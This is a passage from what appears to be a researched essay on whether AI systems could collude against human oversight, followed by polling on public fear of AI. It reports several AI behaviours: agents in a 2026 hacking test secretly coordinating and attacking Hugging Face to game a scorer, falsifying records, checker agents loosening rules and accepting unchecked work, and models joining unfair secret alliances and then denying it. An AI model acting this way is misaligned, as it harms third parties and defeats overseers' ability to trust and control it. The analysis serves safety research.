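| People switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a zero-sum game, the payoffs would add up to the same total in every row, after adjusting for the units. Here the totals differ, and both systems prefer the coin toss to being switched off. Even with unrelated aims, both can gain by defeating people together.

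But the two systems would have no reason to cooperate if their aims were exact opposites, for example if one wanted as many sugar crystals as possible and the other as few as possible. A victory would be worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, so the coin toss would be worth 0 to each on average, the same as if people switched both off. Yudkowsky thought that such systems might have an incentive to betray each other, but that building them would require far more control over the aims of AI systems than anyone has. Cannell thought that reversing a system's aims would be fairly easy.

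The table is strong evidence that different aims aren't enough to stop AI systems from combining against people. But it doesn't show that the two systems could trust each other. Before the attack, either could report the other to people for a reward. After the attack, the stronger one could refuse to toss the coin. So Yudkowsky also needs to explain how the systems could make an agreement that they would all keep.

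### Cooperation by reading or predicting one another

Suppose that two AI auditors know about each other's misconduct. Each must decide once, with no contact, whether to report the other. The numbers show how well one auditor does:

| This auditor's choice | The other keeps quiet | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 3 | 0 |
| Report | 5 | 1 |

Each auditor does better by reporting, whatever the other does: it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps quiet, and 1 instead of 0 if the other reports. If both report, each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had kept quiet. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people would like potential plotters to face it.

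But suppose that each auditor can read the other's program before acting. Each could then keep quiet if the other's program is identical to its own, and report otherwise. If both follow this rule, both keep quiet and each gets 3. If one switches to a different program, the other sees the change and reports, so the one that switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing its program alone. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

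The two programs don't need to exchange promises or meet more than once, so people couldn't prevent this kind of cooperation by limiting ordinary messages or erasing memories. The rule is fragile, because a one-character difference between the programs would stop them from cooperating. But researchers have designed more flexible programs, which cooperate whenever they can prove that the other program will cooperate too.

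Yudkowsky imagines a looser arrangement, in which each system simulates a range of minds that the others might have, and cooperates if they seem likely enough to cooperate in return. Suppose each auditor predicts the other's choice correctly with probability q, and keeps quiet only if it predicts the other will. Then an auditor that keeps quiet gets 3q on average, and one that reports gets q + 5(1 − q). Keeping quiet is better if q is more than 5/7, or about 71%, so the auditors wouldn't need to predict each other perfectly.

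This calculation depends on an unusual way of making decisions. An ordinary reasoner would think that the other auditor had already made its prediction, so reporting couldn't change that prediction and would still leave the reasoner better off. A system that follows logical decision theory evaluates each choice as if its reasoning would lead to that choice everywhere the reasoning occurs, including in its copies and in other systems' predictions of it. It therefore keeps quiet, because if it decided to report, a good predictor would have expected this and would report too.

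Two systems that both reason this way could cooperate without any contact, which would undermine Alexander's hope that people could intercept the plotters' messages. People couldn't join the alliance, because they can't predict a superintelligent system well enough to offer it the same kind of deal. Yudkowsky adds that if people could predict AI systems that well, they could negotiate with a single system and wouldn't need to set several against one another.

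A neural network is much harder to read than a short program, though, because even its developers can't work out from billions of numbers what it will do in every situation. Much more capable systems might be able to, but Drexler proposes limiting the information they have about one another.

Systems in a large group would also need to predict one another much more accurately than the two auditors would. Suppose that 20 systems each have to judge correctly that the rest will cooperate, and that one mistake ruins the plot. If each is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all 20 will be right only about 36% of the time. If each is right 99.9% of the time, all 20 will be right about 98% of the time. A large group is therefore a good defence against collusion unless the systems can predict one another almost perfectly.

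Good predictions still aren't enough if some systems make decisions in the ordinary way. Such a system might foresee that all the others would keep quiet, and then report them for the reward. The systems also have to agree on a plan. Sugar and protein systems might both think of dividing the Earth equally, but 20 systems with different amounts of power may have no obvious way to divide it. They would also need to choose the same moment to act, without discussing it.

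The systems would also have to know that the opportunity was real. If a system has seen thousands of staged situations in training, another system's apparent willingness to join a plot may be part of a test. A participant in the exchange with Yudkowsky similarly argued that a system that knows only the question it has been asked can't tell whether deception would help it or lead its developers to retrain it. This is less reassuring about an agent that has worked on the same project for a week, since it has had time to learn a lot about its situation.

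Alexander calls this kind of cooperation "creepy acausal bargaining" and expects AI systems to be good at alignment research before they are capable of such bargaining. Human geniuses don't seem able to make these deals, so AI systems at about their level may not be able to either. He therefore treats the bargaining as another dangerous technology that helpful AI might arrive in time to prevent. This part of the collusion argument thus depends on the same period of useful help as the first argument, and both are weaker if that period is very short.

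### Could people be part of the coalition?

Cannell accepted that AI systems might form alliances, but saw no reason why people would always be the target. If two AI systems have unrelated aims, neither has any more in common with the other than with humanity. One of them could be just as likely to join people against the other system as to join that system against people.

In a simple bargaining game, AI systems have no more reason to ally with each other than with people. Suppose people, the sugar system and the protein system are about equally powerful, and any two can defeat the third. If the two AI systems agree to split everything equally, people can offer the sugar system 60% to change sides. The protein system can then offer people half, which is more than the 40% they would have kept. Whichever two are allied, the one left out can always make one of them a better offer.

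Real people might have less to offer. Cannell's argument assumes that people still have enough power to be worth having as allies. That is much more plausible while they run the power stations and own the computers than after AI systems have taken over most of that work. AI systems would also have to trust people's promises. A misaligned system offered a million dollars to confess might reasonably worry that its developers would keep the money and retrain it.

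Cannell also hoped some of the AI systems would be at least partly aligned. Suppose each of 20 systems has a 10% chance of being aligned enough to side with people. If the chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. If all 20 systems come from one training method that either works or fails, the chance that any will is only 10%. So variety could help people find allies, just as it helps them find defectors.

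Cannell thought that partly aligned systems could make up for one another's faults. One system might want to preserve humanity but remove all pleasure, while another might want to preserve humanity and increase pleasure. They could compromise by preserving humanity and leaving pleasure alone. He argued that the ability to cooperate would favour the aligned side, because systems that share an aim have a strong reason to work together.

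He compared this with the Second World War, in which the democracies had more in common with one another than the Axis powers did. Another participant objected that the Soviet Union, which wasn't a democracy, did much to defeat Germany. The objection is fair, but the Soviet example also suggests that people could gain from an alliance with an AI system whose aims they don't share, at least until they have dealt with the common enemy.

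Another participant could still imagine all 20 systems killing humanity at once and dividing up the universe. In that scenario, the partly aligned systems would make the result only slightly better. Cannell also didn't expect people to stay in charge permanently. A coalition that spares humanity might still leave it with little power, which could count as a takeover.

Drexler answered that Yudkowsky had described what the systems would prefer without stating the assumptions that would make collusion reliable. In 2019 Drexler had already quoted Christiano's complaint that the argument for robust collusion relied on many unstated assumptions, which nobody could assess until someone set them out. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect a formal proof. He said that some possible group of AI systems would certainly fail to cooperate, but he doubted that present training methods would produce such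 a group at superintelligent levels.

Drexler also considered a worst case, in which isolated superintelligent systems work out that others like them exist and use a special decision theory to collude. He argued that systems this intelligent would also work out that people had built very different systems to judge and compete with them, and would correctly conclude that colluding was too risky or wouldn't work.

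That answer is good if the judges really differ from one another and have reasons to report what they find, but much weaker if they would also gain from the plot and can predict that everyone else will join. Yudkowsky hasn't shown that superintelligent systems could predict one another that well, and Drexler hasn't shown that people could keep the systems different enough to prevent it.

One researcher who found Drexler's argument convincing took a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. He thought people could make collusion very unlikely, but only with careful design and many systems. He agreed with Yudkowsky that if there were only two systems and no other constraints, collusion would become almost certain as the systems became more superintelligent. If he's right, companies that rely on one AI system to check another have a safeguard that will weaken as their models improve.

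## What experiments and incidents show about AI collusion

Researchers can test how easily today's AI systems collude and what stops them, though they can't yet test whether superintelligent systems would collude against people. Many of the experiments study pricing in simulated markets, which are convenient for detecting tacit collusion because competing sellers can all gain by keeping prices high at their customers' expense.

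### When a high price pays

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a market in which four companies sell similar products and an AI model sets each company's price. If the four compete, each earns a profit of 0.08 per round. If they all charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20. But a company that then cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 takes customers from the other three and earns 0.34.

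Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on what happens next. Suppose the other sellers respond by competing from then on, so that everyone earns 0.08 in every later round. Keeping the price high is then worthwhile if the weight a seller puts on the next round's profit, compared with this round's, is at least:

(deviation profit − collusive profit) ÷ (deviation profit − competitive profit)

With these figures, the threshold is (0.34 − 0.20) ÷ (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. If a seller values each round's profit at 90% of the previous round's, it gets a total of 2.00 by keeping the price high and 1.06 by cutting it. At 30%, it gets 0.29 by keeping the price high and 0.37 by cutting it. A cut to 1.60 would earn slightly more than a cut to 1.50, which would raise the threshold to about 0.56.

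The other sellers also have to notice the price cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harder collusion becomes when they might miss it. If the sellers in the example had a 50% chance of noticing, the threshold would rise from 0.54 to 0.70, and with a 10% chance it would be 0.92. This supports Drexler's advice to limit what AI systems can see of one another's decisions. Every seller also has to be patient enough, so in theory one impatient seller can ruin the arrangement for the rest.

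### How AI sellers behaved

Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions with agents built on a freely available version of DeepSeek's R1 model. The agents set prices for up to 1,000 rounds without sending messages, and had to infer from their own sales how customers respond to prices. The researchers told patient agents to value each round's profit at 95% of the previous round's, and impatient agents to care only about the current round. They ran each setting ten times.

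| Sellers | Average final price | Compared with the competitive price for two sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% higher |
| Two impatient | $1.47 | About the same |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% higher |
| Two, but only one sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% higher |
| Two patient, one a larger model than the other | $1.78 | 21% higher |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% higher |
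| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% higher |
| Five patient | $1.51 (the lowest of the five) | 3% higher |

Differences in patience or information between the models cut the markup by more than half but didn't eliminate it. A difference in size had almost no effect, apparently because the larger model set the price and the smaller one learned to follow.

The results for four and five sellers are less reassuring than they look, because Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, and competition among more sellers pushes prices lower than that. Lee uses the same demand formula and puts the competitive price for four sellers at $1.33. For five, the formula gives about $1.31. The four sellers charged about 23% more than the competitive price, and the five about 15% more. The three sellers charged $2.00, which by the same formula is the price a monopolist would charge. Adding sellers did make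 collusion harder, since four took much longer to settle on a price than two, and five never settled. But the effect was much smaller than one would infer from the 3% figure.

A shorter check with GPT-5-mini, which the researchers consider more capable, was also less encouraging. Two patient agents priced 57% above the competitive level. Unequal patience reduced this markup only to 36%, and unequal information only to 42%. This is one comparison with five runs per setting, but it suggests that differences between agents may weaken collusion less among stronger models than among weaker ones.

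### Mixing models from different companies

Lee tested whether using a variety of AI models protects customers from collusion. He tried eleven combinations of the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. He measured collusion as the share of the extra monopoly profit that the sellers captured, from 0% (the profit they would earn under competition) to 100% (the profit a monopolist would earn).

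When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79%, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none. In most runs, its prices drifted above the monopoly level, and the sellers lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have by competing.

On average, the mixed markets captured 31% and the unmixed ones 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results varied widely between combinations. Gemini and Claude captured 92%, more than any other combination. Gemini and DeepSeek captured 73%, compared with an average of 48% for those two models in unmixed markets. Claude and DeepSeek captured 33%, below their unmixed average of 52%. The market with all four models captured only 2%, although this result is of borderline statistical significance after correcting for the number of combinations Lee tested.

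A single model could have a large effect on a market. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and stopped lowering its price while the price was still high, and its partners tended to settle near the same level. GPT kept changing its price, so only 11 of the 100 runs that included it ended with a stable price, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without it.

The models also behaved differently from the sellers in the theory, who keep prices high because they fear punishment. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time. DeepSeek could therefore charge six cents less than Gemini and take more of the profit for the rest of the game. In four of the 20 runs with Gemini alone, all four sellers stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. This looks more like habit than strategy, so changing the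 incentives might have less effect than the theory predicts. Lee also ran the models at their lowest reasoning setting. More capable models might be better at punishing one another, and so at keeping a deal.

He describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of models decided how much to sell. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

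These findings are consistent with each other if collusion depends on how the AI systems differ. Sellers colluded less when they had different goals or different information. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a much simpler program that learns by trial and error, the two never settled on a price, because the program couldn't follow the language model's attempts to cooperate. But models from different companies can still coordinate if they have the same instructions and see the same prices. So a company that checks its AI system with another company's model shouldn't assume that this prevents collusion. Giving the checker a different goal and withholding the information the two would need to cooperate would probably help more.

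### What cartel law can offer

Governments have long experience of breaking up cartels, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* is about which of their methods could work on AI.

The easiest precaution against collusion is to forbid it. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices fell close to cost in three of the four settings, below the level ordinary competition would have produced. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a prohibition in the instructions didn't reduce collusion, while an outside enforcement mechanism did. Their models also included GPT-5-mini, so the difference may be due to the wording or the type of market rather than the model. An instruction that works in one market and fails in another is a weak safeguard, and a company that profits from high prices has little reason to write it.

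Enforcement usually means a penalty. Chica and colleagues (2024) penalized simple pricing programs by deducting points whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. Penalties are harder to apply when nobody knows who is responsible. Investigators can often trace a human cartel to a meeting between particular managers, but several AI systems can gradually settle on a high price without any of them proposing it. A developer could also replace a punished model with a nearly identical one with a clean record.

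Competition authorities also reward the first member of a cartel to confess. In 2016 the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion for taking part in a cartel. Another member, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion and paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

The condition for tacit collusion can be used to estimate roughly how large a reward an AI seller would need to confess. In Lee's market, a seller that values each round's profit at 95% of the previous round's gets 4.00 by colluding indefinitely and 1.86 by undercutting the others. The reward would have to exceed the difference of 2.14, or about eleven rounds of collusive profit. It has to be this large because a seller that confesses gives up many rounds of future profit.

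Rewards could also go wrong in ways that matter less with people. An agent that gains by reporting plots might invent some. Copies of one model might expect each other to make the same choice, so none would fear that another will confess first. A reward also works only if the system wants it. People might know what a pricing agent wants because they wrote its instructions, but they wouldn't know this about a scheming system.

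Changing the rules of the market avoids some of these problems. Governments often ask for sealed bids on a contract, so that a cartel member can secretly undercut the agreed price and win before the others can respond. The European Commission has also made container shipping companies stop announcing future price rises, because the announcements helped them coordinate. People could similarly have each AI system submit its answer before it sees the others'. This looks like the most promising idea to borrow, since nobody has to catch a culprit or know how much an AI system values a reward.

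### When AI checkers stop checking

People can trust AI systems that check one another only if the systems keep checking. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied how such systems can stop checking without anyone proposing a deal.

Two agents each complete a task and then judge the other's work, ten times in a row. An agent may accept work only after reading the complete log of how the other agent did it. But the researchers limit messages to a length too short for the log, so the only permitted verdict is to reject. After each verdict, the agent learns whether the other's work was correct. It is correct 87% of the time, so an agent that follows the rule keeps learning that it has rejected correct work.

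After a few rounds, the agents usually write themselves notes that loosen the rule, and then accept work they haven't checked. Shi and colleagues (2026), who designed the game, found that agents accepted unchecked work in 93.6% of runs across ten models. The agents may never agree with each other to do this, so it could be two separate bad habits instead of collusion in the usual sense, but either way, people relying on the check end up with unchecked work.

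One remedy would be to penalise agents for accepting bad work, but the penalty might have to be enormous. Suppose that an agent gains 1 point for a verdict that turns out to be right and loses 1 for a verdict that turns out to be wrong, with an extra penalty for accepting bad work. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting it unchecked pays unless the extra penalty is at least:

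(4p − 2) ÷ (1 − p)

The penalty has to be about 11 points when p is 87% and 196 when p is 99%. So the more reliable AI systems become, the more a checker gains by approving their work without looking.

Luo and colleagues trained the agents with a different reward, which penalised any acceptance without the log, even if the work was correct. The share of rounds in which both agents accepted unchecked work fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable change in how well they did their own tasks. A trained agent also kept rejecting unchecked work when its partner was untrained.

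This is good evidence that developers can correct the habit once they know about it. But the training relied on a simple automatic test of whether the log had arrived, and nobody has an equally simple test of whether a checker has properly examined an argument that a new model is aligned.

### Offering agents a secret advantage

Unlike the sellers and the checkers, which drifted into collusion, the agents in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* had an explicit choice. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered one of four players in a game either a secret channel to another player or secret hints for the two of them, and told it that this would be unfair to everyone else. The player could decline without penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner, who could also decline. One game involved bluffing at cards, and the other involved gathering apples while keeping a shared river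 clean.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the secret channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused when the tools were described as unfair. Without that description, Claude accepted the secret channel every time and the hints about half the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. Some of them denied having accepted when only their public report was visible.

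The models were also more careful when the wording of the offer raised ethical concerns. None of the larger models then accepted either tool more than 16% of the time. When GPT-4.1 wasn't instructed to maximise its survival and points, it accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of 100%, but it still always accepted the channel.

Many of the alliances failed because the chosen partner refused. GPT-4.1 always accepted the hints, but in 97% of cases it then invited Claude, which declined every invitation, so only 3% of its alliances went ahead. The figure was 5% for DeepSeek-R1, which also preferred Claude.

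This somewhat supports the hope that variety makes plots harder, because an agent willing to collude may approach one that isn't. But an agent that had learned which others refuse could ask a different one. Claude also turned down fair tools that every player could use, so it may not have been objecting to unfairness when it refused. A refusal is also much less useful to people than a warning, and the experiment can't show whether any player would have reported the offer, because players could only accept or refuse.

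When alliances did form, they worked. In the card game, players with a secret channel challenged others' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 points to 32. Nearly three-quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. Only four small models played the full games, so it isn't clear how well the larger ones would have used the tools.

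Collusion is also easy to excuse in a game. Players are supposed to deceive one another in a bluffing game, the offer came from the game's designer, and nobody outside the game lost anything. When Zeng and Rudzicz left the designer out of the offer, GPT-4.1 accepted the secret channel only 52% of the time, although most models behaved as before. The pricing experiments have a similar weakness, since no real customer paid the high prices. These results show that models can coordinate against others and often will when the stakes are imaginary, but they are weak evidence of how often models would do so when real people could be hurt.

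### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a real company was the victim of an incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent was meant to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how some worked together. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

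About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI calls "highly-persistent" and didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't built either model to misbehave.

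The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face don't seem to have wanted to harm it. Many had been given impossible tasks, because an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs in the test can't be hacked in the way the rules require. These agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They did so largely because they believed it would read their transcripts to see whether they had cheated. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never included such a check.

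The agents were surprisingly well organised. One agent coordinated hundreds of others and gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents made rules about who was in charge of shared equipment and who could stop a piece of work, although they sometimes came into conflict. Some ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

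A selfish player in the pricing games or the prisoner's dilemma would never do this. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher noted that the agents' training had in some cases included working with other agents, which might explain it. If so, paying AI systems to betray a plot may be less effective in practice than in theory, because it relies on each system putting its own interests first.

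When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, leaving at most about 50 that stayed out. Agents' reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. Some of those that stayed out may have refused, but others may have been busy with something else or no longer running, so these figures don't establish whether any agent refused on principle or tried to alert people. If one did raise the alarm, it didn't stop the others for long, since OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its systems between 13 and 19 July.

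The attack on Hugging Face lost most of its force early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped simultaneously. METR doesn't know why. The attackers had learned little that would help them fool the scorer. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

Alexander expected people to notice an AI revolt because the systems would have to discuss it at length. These agents discussed their plans at length on OpenAI's own computers and described them openly in their reasoning. They had been exchanging messages for more than two days before the attack began. So even a plot that leaves plenty of evidence can go ahead if nobody reads the evidence in time.

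The transcripts were also so long that METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied about what it found, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The false records that METR found were small, obvious tests by agents trying to deceive the scorer, not people, but more careful falsification might have gone unnoticed.

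The 1,200 agents were a small fraction of the tens of thousands in the test. Most of the others presumably never found the message board, so nobody knows how many would have joined.

### Drexler's conditions in the attack

Drexler's six conditions explain fairly well why these agents could combine so easily:

| Condition | What happened | Effect on collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | About 700 agents took part | Harder in principle |
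| Effect of a defector | The others could carry on without any one agent | Easier |
| Similarity | About 95% were copies of one model, and all had the same kind of task | Easier |
| Communication | OpenAI meant to prevent it, but the agents found a way | Easier |
| Repetition | They worked together for days and could see one another's messages | Easier |
| Shared knowledge | They pooled what they knew, and many shared the same false belief about the scorer | Easier |

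Only the number of agents should have made collusion harder. That number mattered less than it seems to because nearly all the agents were copies, and copies may make far fewer than 700 separate decisions.

The attack therefore doesn't refute Drexler's claim that people can prevent collusion, because OpenAI's arrangements met almost none of his conditions. But it is strong evidence against his expectation that ordinary engineering would meet most of them. OpenAI had good reason to keep the agents from communicating, since that would spoil the test, but it failed. It also had an ordinary reason to use many copies of one model, because it wanted to find out what that model could do.

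The attack also doesn't settle whether systems with different aims would work together, the case Yudkowsky and Drexler argued about. These agents all wanted to pass the same test, and most of them gave up very little by helping one another, so they had much less to bargain over than Alexander's sugar and protein systems would.

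## Is public fear of AI rising, and fear of what?

Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face can also frighten people, and the third argument for lower risk relies on frightened voters to make governments act in time. But "fear of AI" can mean several things, and pollsters measure at least four:

- general concern, such as feeling more worried than excited about AI
- fear of a particular harm, such as losing a job
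- belief that AI could end humanity
- salience, meaning how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act

General concern about AI isn't enough for the argument. Someone may dislike AI because it fills the internet with fake videos. A law that made companies label those videos might satisfy that person without making a takeover any less likely. Someone else may think AI could kill everyone but vote entirely on the price of food, so politicians lose no votes by ignoring that fear.

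The argument is strongest if many people fear losing control of AI and vote accordingly. Other fears could still help by accident. If a town refuses a data centre (a building full of computers that train and run AI) because of the noise, it also makes it slightly harder to build more powerful AI.

### When concern rose

The longest comparable series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel:

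| Date | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise happened in less than eight months, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Pew's change to the question's wording after 2021 can't explain the jump, because the December 2022 poll already used the current wording and its result was almost the same as in 2021. The figure has barely moved since the summer of 2023.

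Alexander published his argument in March 2023, in the middle of that jump. Concern among Americans as a whole hasn't kept climbing since the jump.

Pew Research Center (2026) reports that concern about AI is still rising among people under 30, while among people aged 30 and over it rose mainly in the first two years. In June 2026, 55% of people under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first time a majority of that group had been.

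Some other pollsters have found a recent rise in concern about AI among adults in general. In a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025 (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*).

The size of the rise depends heavily on the starting date, though. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac's comparison also starts in 2025, so part of its 11-point rise may be a recovery from a temporary low. Among people under 30, however, Gallup's figure rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

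YouGov's polls suggest that Americans' opinion of AI worsened quickly and then levelled off. The share who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025), and was 46% in the spring of 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

All of these polls came before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the public warnings from AI researchers in September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September in which 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society. This was the highest share since the question was first asked in March, but it was only three points above August, a difference that could easily be chance in a poll of 1,277 people. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports an October poll by the Associated Press and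 the research centre NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. That is a high level of concern, but a single poll can't show that it was rising.

These are all polls of Americans. American opinion matters a lot because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in the US, but it puts much less pressure on Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. If only Americans became frightened, the argument would apply to only some of the companies that might build a dangerous system.

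### Fear for jobs, computers and human control

An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 asked about particular dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* carries ABC's report of the results:

| Possible result of AI's growth | Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
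| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humanity dies out | 33% |

Hacking may have come first because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face three months earlier, although one poll can't establish that.

More people called AI bad for society (57%) than bad for them personally (49%), while 50% called it good for them personally. The gap was larger in YouGov's spring poll, where 46% expected bad effects on society and 28% on their own lives.

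Fear for jobs follows the same pattern. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in a year, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Pew found that the share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. But workers' worry about their own jobs barely changed. In YouGov's polls, 35% of workers in July 2023 and 36% in spring 2026 were worried that AI would eliminate their job or reduce their hours or pay.

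That could change if many people lose their jobs, and they might then demand strong measures. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the widespread problems people fear. These policies could help people who had lost their jobs but would do little to stop a misaligned system from taking over.

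Personal benefits could also weaken support for caution. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, and 27% expected it to be bad. If AI becomes more useful, more people will have something to lose from a slowdown. So far, though, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans' views of AI worsened even as they used it more.

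The fears closest to the takeover argument are about losing control. In YouGov's spring poll, 57% were very concerned about a decline in human oversight of decisions. Of the fifteen dangers listed, only misleading fake video and audio worried more people (63%), while the replacement of human jobs worried 45%. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

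This is more encouraging for the argument than the 33% who see a high risk of extinction, since AI systems could take control without killing anyone. But "human oversight" is vague, and someone worried about a computer rejecting their loan application could give the same answer as someone worried about a takeover.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. But governments could respond to the more common fear by pursuing criminals who use AI, without restricting how companies build it.

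### How many people fear extinction?

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share fell to 43% that November (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023) and to 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. It then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June and 45% in spring 2026.

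So fear of extinction has risen since 2024, but only to about its 2023 level. The latest of these polls had a margin of error of about four points, so the fall and later rise are probably real, but the difference between 46% and 45% is too small to be meaningful. That poll was also taken before the summer and autumn of 2026, when the news covered the danger much more.

People can tell a pollster they are "concerned" without being very afraid. In 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction each worried more Americans than AI did. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were still concerned. Some of them may have been thinking of AI, but others were probably thinking of nuclear weapons.

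The answer depends a great deal on the wording, as four polls from 2026 show:

| Poll | Month | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | March–April | They are very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| The Argument | May–June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico/Public First | September | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
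| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October | There is a high risk of human extinction from AI's growth | 33% |

The last two polls were only a month apart, but one figure is almost twice the other. Opinion may not have changed in between. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), Politico's 63% combined 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Without the moderate group, the total is 37%, close to ABC's 33%.

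A newspaper could therefore accurately report either that most Americans see a risk of extinction or that about a third do. Neither poll asked for a probability, so people in the moderate group may think humanity will very probably survive. A researcher who gave the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, 10%, could reasonably call that a moderate risk.

Politicians in either party would find plenty of supporters who fear AI. In the Politico poll, 43% of voters on the left and 34% on the right chose one of the two most worried answers. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes the difference between Republicans and Democrats in that poll as small, which slightly understates it. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

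### Slower, but faster than China

Most Americans want more caution. In YouGov's spring poll, 75% wanted more regulation of AI. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said that slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. In Politico's poll, 48% supported a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue unabated.

Very few people want to stop AI completely, according to CBS. Most think it could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and most think the US has to develop it faster than China does. This complicates the argument from fear, because the same person can want American companies to slow down and to stay ahead.

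When the Reuters/Ipsos poll asked people whether safe and responsible development or staying ahead of the rest of the world was more important, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. That suggests many people would put safety first if they had to choose. But the question didn't name China or describe what the US might lose by falling behind, as opponents of a slowdown certainly would.

### How much AI matters to voters

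In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, which the magazine The Argument ran in May and June 2026, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

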